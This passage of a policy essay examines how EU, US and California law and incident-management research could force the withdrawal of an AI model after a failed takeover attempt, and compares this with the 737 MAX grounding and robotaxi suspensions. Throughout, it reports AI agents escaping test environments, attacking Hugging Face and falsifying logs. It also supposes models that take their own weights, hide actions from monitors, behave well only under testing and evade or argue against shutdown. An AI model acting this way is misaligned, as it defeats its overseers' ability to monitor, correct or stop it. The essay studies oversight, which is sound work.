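The European Union has gone further. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission, its executive, request that a provider withdraw a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the office's powers as escalating roughly as follows.

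1. The AI Office asks the provider for documents and information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model.
3. The office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about what to change.
4. The Commission requests a measure, which can be as strong as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.
5. If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it.

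The European Commission's *Article 92* page describes how the AI Office evaluates a model. The Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can then appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. An alert from the EU's scientific panel, a group of outside experts, can prompt an evaluation.

The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. The text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page sets no such condition for a withdrawal, which only has to be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, this would let the Commission request a withdrawal without evaluating the model. In practice, it would probably evaluate the model first, because it would otherwise struggle to show that its strongest measure was necessary.

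The dialogue could easily end the matter before that. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The developer in the example would presumably offer the local patch it had already made, perhaps with some extra monitoring, and the matter would be settled if the Commission accepted.

A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings to the provider and hear the provider's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

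This is probably enough to get a model off the European market. The hypothetical developer in the section on competition stood to lose $3 billion in sales if it withdrew its model everywhere. If a fifth of those sales were in the EU, withdrawing only there would cost it $0.6 billion. If its turnover were $50 billion, refusing to withdraw could cost it $1.5 billion. A company that looked only at these figures would withdraw the model in Europe and keep selling it everywhere else.

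The EU has since amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's marked-up text, current to July 27, 2026, shows no changes to Article 93.

### What the Commission has done since August

The European Commission could start using these powers on August 2, 2026, but it calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where discussions are not sufficient. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies about the hacking incidents on July 31.

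The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 11, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

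In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the Commission's questions cover security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The public record covers only this first step of the sequence, and none of these reports mentions an evaluation of either company's models or a request to withdraw one.

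Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act very clearly does not apply to testing. A Commission official answered that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but can enforce it once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

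The exemption would matter less in the example, because the model is already on sale. The harder problem is how far a withdrawal would extend, because Article 93 refers to "the model" and to making it available on the market. The Commission could also request the withdrawal of related models on sale in Europe, but it would probably have to justify each request separately. A copy doing research in a Californian office is not on the European market, so the developer could probably keep using it there unless it caused trouble in Europe.

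The process could also take a long time. Christoph compares it with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, where none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. He also says the AI Office is understaffed. In June, by contrast, a US export control order took Anthropic's two newest models offline within hours. The Commission could move faster if it were frightened enough, but Article 93 contains no emergency procedure.

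### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, provides for emergencies. It would apply to AI systems that used more than $100 million of computing power in development. Their developers would have to maintain the ability to cut off users, stop the model from running and shut it down. They would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

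The example fits the bill's definition of a reportable incident. A model gaining access to its own weights without permission, or hiding its actions from a monitor, would qualify even if it did no damage. The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could then order the developer to take measures up to a full shutdown. The Secretary would only have to determine that an incident had occurred, not prove that other copies would do the same thing.

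The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Delay usually helps the developer, but here it would hurt, because the model would be off while the two sides argued about whether the attempt was isolated.

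The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, though, and the developer would argue that one closed network route does not justify a shutdown. Lieu describes the approach as restricting a model first and shutting it down only if lesser measures are not enough. When writing its rules, Homeland Security would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder steps such as slowing the model down or moving customers to an earlier version. These provisions are sensible for most incidents, but after a takeover attempt, an earlier version might have the same fault.

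The bill leaves unclear whether an order could cover related models or models used only inside the company. It applies to a company that makes "such technology" available to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If the phrase means one particular model, the bill excludes research models without customers, such as IM1, and any model launched this year, because it earned nothing last year. The sponsors are very unlikely to have wanted that, which favours a broader reading that counts all of a company's large models together. Homeland Security could settle the question, since the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

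The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing". Its text is dated July 13, before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the sponsors may not have considered a test that affects outside systems. Lieu has since cited the hacks as a reason to pass the bill. But OpenAI could argue that its agents were being tested at the time, and a court would have to decide whether breaking into another company's servers still counts as testing. The Commission handles this better by taking the position that its law applies once a model escapes and does harm.

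Disobeying an order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $183 million a day, so a company might find it cheaper to pay than to obey. But the government could also ask a court to enforce the order, and few companies would want to defend themselves in court after a takeover attempt.

A legal duty to have a switch does not guarantee that the switch will work. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September. The bill would have the government check that a developer had carried out an order, but it does not itself require regular drills beforehand. It also has no specific provision for copies that a developer cannot reach, such as Claude on the Pentagon's classified network.

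None of this is law. On August 6, 2026, Rep. Ted Lieu was still urging Congress to pass the "AI Kill Switch" bill (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If the bill is not law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A court could order a withdrawal without a new law. California sued OpenAI in November over agents that escaped their test environments, and it is seeking an order requiring safeguards. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

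An order requiring safeguards would work as a withdrawal if it barred OpenAI from running a model until certain protections were in place. If OpenAI could keep the model in use while adding them, the order would instead produce a local patch supervised by a judge. The second outcome looks more likely because California has reportedly asked for safeguards, not for the removal of any model from sale.

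A court order has one advantage over Article 93. It binds the company, so a judge could write it to cover related models and models that only employees use. But the state would have to show why each model was dangerous, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's own records.

A suit over the example would be harder to bring, because the attempt failed and nobody came to harm. The attack on Hugging Face did have a victim. Bot Mutiny lists a separate suit in which a legal nonprofit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law through that attack. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. If an instance had tried to copy its weights to a server that the developer rented, it might be hard to say which law anyone had broken.

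Lawsuits also tend to come late. California sued about four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Judges can act faster when someone asks for urgent relief, as when Anthropic won its first ruling against the Pentagon within a month of the ban. But people can't sue over an incident they don't know about, and in the example nobody outside the company knows.

### The example under each measure

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who learns of the attempt, and when | Who decides which models stop | Related models and internal use |
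|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | SB 53 in force; RAISE Act from January 1, 2027 | State officials, within 15 days in California (24 hours if the threat is imminent) and 72 hours in New York | The developer | SB 53 requires summaries of risk from internal use |
| Article 93 | Enforceable since August 2; no known withdrawal request | The AI Office, if the attempt counts as a serious incident or someone tells it | The Commission | Related models on the EU market, probably one by one; internal use is doubtful |
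| AI Kill Switch Act | A bill | Homeland Security, within 15 days | The Homeland Security Secretary | Depends on how the department defines the technology |
| A suit like California's | Case against OpenAI pending | Anyone the company or a whistleblower tells | A judge | Could include both |

The EU entry has a condition because providers may not have to report a failed takeover attempt. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, but the AI Act defines these mainly by the harm they cause, and a failed attempt may cause none. The AI Office may therefore need a whistleblower to tell it about such an attempt, and according to Mätzler it has a channel for whistleblowers.

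### Grading the response and proving that it is safe to restart

These laws cover stopping a model in much more detail than restarting it. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor Article 93 sets a test that a model must pass before it returns. Two papers from 2026 discuss what should happen between the first response and the restart.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes different responses to accidents and adversaries. In an accident, AI systems get out of control without any of them intending it, for example because many agents interact too quickly for people to follow. Automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading in a crash, suit this case because they cut the systems off and people can reset the breakers fairly quickly. An adversary works against the people trying to stop it, so the response should escalate in steps, with each step kept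 in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

The steps are graded by how much damage they would cause. The mildest class includes closer monitoring and isolating one system, and disrupts no more than a single data centre. The next includes shutting down computing clusters and parts of networks, and the most severe extends to power supplies. Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of steps only when the harm from the incident is roughly as large as the harm the steps would cause. Withdrawing a model family doesn't fit neatly into these classes, because it would affect far more than one data centre but leave the networks and power on.

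For a developer that calls an attempt isolated, it matters a great deal whether people see the attempt as an accident or the model as an adversary. If people accept that it was an accident, the model can return after a reset and some checks, which Gruetzemacher would carry out with the model in a restricted "safe mode". If they treat the model as an adversary, it stays off until someone shows that it is safe. The same incident could lead to a short interruption or a long withdrawal, depending on how people classify it in the first few days. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would be hard to classify even now, since they worked together against OpenAI's restrictions, but mostly to pass a test.

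Gruetzemacher insists on proof because lifting restrictions too early would bring back the original danger. An adversarial model might have hidden copies of itself on ordinary people's devices, ready to start again once the news suggested that the emergency was over. This is speculative, and current models may not be able to do it. The paper also doesn't cover how to detect an incident or verify what happened, so it leaves open what proof would be enough. Proof is hardest to get for a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. In one of the paper's examples, an agent spreads malware from a data centre. The response ends that instance and either stops further testing of the model or moves it somewhere more secure, but the example doesn't mention the model's other copies.

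Carlucci and colleagues are more concerned with who makes the decision. They built a model of a typical company from what developers had published about their safety procedures. The published material names an executive who can authorise the temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with the authority to pause or restrict a model that has become less trustworthy, or to replace it with a weaker one. Developers may well have given someone this authority without publishing it, but an official trying to enforce a withdrawal would need to know who that person is. OpenAI has since described its shutdown procedures in more detail.

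Their conditions for continuing are more concrete than Gruetzemacher's. If a model can do more than its safeguards were built to handle, the company must strengthen the safeguards or limit the model to what they can cover. If the company can no longer shut a model down or undo its changes, it must restore that ability before continuing. A developer could show that it had met both conditions without proving what the model's goals are, although neither would show that the model was safe.

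They also warn that monitoring tuned to one model may not work well on the next. They are discussing upgrades, but the same problem could arise when a company withdraws a model and quickly replaces it. The replacement would need its own checks before it took over sensitive work, while everyone was in a hurry to restore services.

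## Grounding a fleet that shares one design: the Boeing 737 MAX and driverless taxis

Transport regulators have already had to decide what to do with hundreds of near-identical machines after one failed. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing everyone on board, and the other aircraft kept flying until a second one crashed in March 2019. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco, and Cruise's whole driverless fleet stopped within the month. In November 2026, California barred the cars of Waymo, another driverless taxi company, from freeways but let them keep operating on city streets.

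### The first crash and the directive to pilots

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A flight control program called MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. The program relied on a single sensor to measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air, and that sensor gave false readings. Every MAX had the same program, so a faulty sensor could cause the same problem on any of them.

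Most pilots did not know MCAS existed. Boeing had designed the MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo and wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the new model without simulator training. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how Boeing got the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to approve leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

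Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on November 6, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both told pilots to use an existing procedure for a stabiliser (the tail surface that tilts the nose up or down) that moves by itself. Neither mentioned MCAS. The FAA had cut the name from its draft, and later explained that an unfamiliar term might confuse a crew in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that pilots would take longer to diagnose an MCAS failure because it looked quite different from the problem this procedure was written for. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on November 10, after many had asked for information.

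The directive was a local patch, because it left the fault in every aircraft and relied on an alert crew to contain it. The FAA's head later wrote that, by the time the agency issued the directive, it had already decided that the permanent remedy was to redesign MCAS. So the FAA let the MAX keep flying even though it knew the aircraft shared a fault.

### What the estimate of 15 crashes meant

In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that if nobody fixed MCAS, there would be 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian. The committee says this assumed 4,800 aircraft and 30 years. The case for grounding was weaker than these totals make it look, because the FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and so was deciding about several months of flying by a few hundred aircraft.

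By a rough calculation, that risk would have looked small. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15.4 crashes is about one per 9,400 aircraft-years. Between the two crashes, the fleet grew from roughly 240 aircraft to 387 and flew for about 110 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash in those months was only about 1%. It might be twice that, since few of the 4,800 aircraft would fly for the full 30 years.

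The estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If one in 10 would fail, the chance of a second crash in those months rises to more than 10%. In late 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to the same failure in a simulator, where FAA guidance allows four, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing told the committee it could find no record of sharing the test result with the FAA.

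The FAA was relying on pilots to cut the danger from MCAS a hundredfold, the same factor OpenAI cited for the production setup around GPT-5.6 Sol. The soundness of each decision to continue depended on the strength of the evidence for the safeguard.

### Blaming the crew

The committee found that Boeing and the FAA were quick to blame the Lion Air pilots. In November 2018, Boeing told American Airlines' pilots that the trained pilot was part of the system, so MCAS did not really depend on a single sensor. In February 2019, the FAA's safety chief, Ali Bahrami, briefed two of the committee's leading members, and the FAA described the crash to them as a "one-off".

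This explanation was partly true. Indonesian investigators later found failings in the airline's maintenance and the crew's coordination, as well as in the aircraft's design. But the other aircraft were not much safer, because their pilots had the same training and had heard just as little about MCAS. To call the crash a one-off, the FAA needed a reason to think the next crew would do better, and its main reason was a directive that didn't mention MCAS by name.

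The FAA has acted much faster when there was no crew to blame. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) notes that the agency grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after battery fires that killed nobody. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737-9 over Portland, again without deaths, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that type within hours. Embarrassment over its handling of the MAX in 2019 may also explain the FAA's speed in 2024, but it can't explain the 2013 grounding. After a takeover attempt, the blame could fall on a hacker, a careless customer or an open network route, as it fell on the pilots in 2018.

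### How the fleet came to a stop

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded its MAX aircraft the next day, while the FAA said it had no data to justify any action. Australia, Singapore, Britain, France and Germany had followed China by March 12. That evening the FAA said its review showed "no systemic performance issues". More than 40 countries acted before the United States did, according to MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets*.

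On the morning of March 13, Boeing showed the FAA the paths of the two flights overlaid, and they matched. A part from the wreckage also showed that the wing flaps had been up, which is when MCAS operates. Bahrami immediately told the FAA's acting head that they needed to ground the fleet, and the order came that afternoon. Boeing also recommended the grounding, though Business Jet Traveler reports that the company still expressed "full confidence" in the aircraft.

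Some FAA engineers had wanted to act sooner. The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges* says that after the second crash, engineers estimated a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, more than ten times the risk implied by the December figures. Managers had not reviewed the estimate because they lacked detailed flight data. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* gives a more favorable account of the same official review, in which the FAA was waiting for better data and did not override its staff. Both accounts can be true, since waiting for better data meant not acting on the engineers' estimate.

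Regulators abroad had no better evidence than the FAA, but they stopped the aircraft until someone could show that it was safe, while the FAA waited for evidence of danger before grounding it. Grounding the MAX was also harder for the FAA because it had approved the design. As late as February 2019, it concluded in a draft review of MCAS that Boeing had complied with the rules. China and Europe had their own aircraft makers and less to lose, although this doesn't show that commercial motives determined their decisions. A government without a leading AI developer might likewise act first against a dangerous model, though only in its own market, as the EU could under Article 93.

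### The terms of return

Boeing told the American Airlines pilots that new software would take about six weeks. The FAA did not clear the MAX to fly again until November 18, 2020, 20 months after the grounding. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that the investigations had identified seven safety issues, and that Boeing's new software used two flight control computers at once. Under the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), airlines had to correct and maintain each aircraft and train their pilots before returning the aircraft to service.

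During the original approval, the FAA handed the final decision on MCAS to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020). This time the FAA itself decided whether the design changes met the rules, HSToday reports. But the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. So even when a regulator makes the final decision, it may still depend on the company for the tests that inform it.

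The long grounding exposed faults unrelated to the crashes. Some wires ran too close together, and in January 2020 the flight computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly with new software that had worked in simulators. Such discoveries are a good reason for a slow return. But an AI model would be out of date after 20 months, so its developer would probably replace it instead, possibly with a related model that had the same fault. Boeing kept building the MAX for most of 2019 and had about 400 in storage by December. A developer could similarly keep training a model's successors while the model was offline.

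### Cruise in October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023).

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that the collision video Cruise first showed it ended before the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. On October 24, the department suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. The department's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information among the grounds. The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date, but Cruise could still test cars with a safety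 driver on board.

The order applied only in California. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country, and in November it recalled all 950 of them to change how the software responded after a collision. The recall confirmed that the fault was in every car. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition. The DMV had left Cruise a way to get its permits back, so the decision was General Motors' own, though losing more than a year of progress probably contributed to it.

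Cruise had permission for 300 driverless cars in San Francisco until August, two months before the October suspension. NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023) reports that the DMV then halved the number after a collision with a fire engine. Both regulators therefore responded to a first serious incident with a limited measure and stopped the fleet after another.

### Waymo in November 2026

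Waymo paused freeway trips in May after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, then resumed the trips in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* explains that the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, or gave priority to avoiding another hazard.

The repair did not prevent further incidents. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A widely shared video also showed a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. The DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety" and restricted the company's permit on November 11, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series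 Of Incidents*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) adds that the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems.

Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Like Cruise, it went further than the regulator had asked. A company whose cars run the same software in every state would find it hard to explain why they were an imminent hazard only in California.

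The DMV restricted where the taxis could drive but left the fleet in service. That was reasonable, because the failures had occurred on freeways, where a wrong turn into a work zone is especially dangerous, and nobody had been hurt. New rules may also have made such a restriction easier to impose. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes broader enforcement tools, including restrictions on permits. A regulator with more options can act sooner, but it also has less reason to ground a whole fleet.

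### Why the responses differed

| | 737 MAX, after the first crash | Cruise, October 2023 | Waymo, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 189 deaths | One serious injury | None, according to Waymo |
| Who else could take the blame | The crew and the airline | The driver who fled, but only for the first impact | Nobody obvious |
| Size of the service | About 240 aircraft worldwide | At most a few hundred cars in San Francisco | More than half a million rides a week |
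| First response | A directive to pilots | Suspension of driverless permits | A ban on freeways only |

The severity of the harm explains almost none of the difference in response, since the deadliest accident got the mildest response. Legal power doesn't explain much either, because the FAA could have grounded the MAX immediately in November 2018, just as the DMV could immediately suspend Cruise. The evidence of a shared fault was also strong in both cases. If anything, the FAA understood the fault in the MAX better in its first weeks than the DMV understood Cruise's software.

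The number of people who relied on the service fits the pattern better. By March 2019, 59 airlines flew the MAX, and grounding it meant cancelling flights around the world. Cruise's passengers could take an ordinary taxi. Waymo's customers fall between these two cases, and they kept most of their service. The reliance was mainly a matter of how hard it was to switch, not of attachment or having no substitute, because airlines had other aircraft but not enough spare ones.

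Boeing's silence about MCAS and its test pilot helped keep the MAX flying, because it made pilots look like a stronger safeguard than they were. In Cruise's case, the DMV found within weeks what it considered a misrepresentation, and used it as a separate ground for suspension. Hiding evidence protects a company until the regulator finds out, and then makes it hard for the regulator to believe what the company says about the rest of the fleet.

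With only three cases, and several factors pointing the same way in each, we can't measure how much each factor mattered. I think the most important were how many people relied on the fleet and whether there was somebody else to blame. A widely used AI model would resemble the MAX in both respects, so developers and governments would probably respond to its first failed takeover attempt with a patch and new instructions for users, and withdraw it only after a second.

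### Where the comparison with AI fails

MCAS had no aims and responded the same way to the same sensor reading, whether the aircraft was on a test flight or full of passengers. Engineers could therefore reproduce the failure, change the program and check that the change worked. The same check would be much weaker evidence about an AI model that could detect a test and behave differently during it.

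Unlike an aircraft, an AI model can also interfere with the investigation. The match between two flight paths convinced the FAA within hours, and nobody had to ask whether the aircraft had altered the data. In OpenAI's July incident, some of the agents falsified records of their own actions. A model that expected a shutdown might also try to evade it by copying its weights elsewhere, or to prevent it by persuading the staff who were deciding.

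Months without an incident are stronger evidence of safety in aviation than in AI. Nobody can overlook an airliner crash, so the FAA at least knew how many there had been, whereas a developer could miss some takeover attempts.

An AI model is in some ways easier to withdraw than an airliner. A developer can stop the copies on its own servers in minutes, and many customers could move to a rival the same week. Airlines could not switch that quickly in 2019, because Airbus had years of orders waiting. But because its customers can leave so quickly, an AI developer has more reason than Boeing had to keep its product on sale.

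The most important difference is that regulators could still ground the MAX after its second crash, whereas nobody could withdraw an AI model family if a second takeover attempt succeeded. The second MAX crash killed 157 people, but it also gave regulators the evidence that finally led them to ground the fleet.
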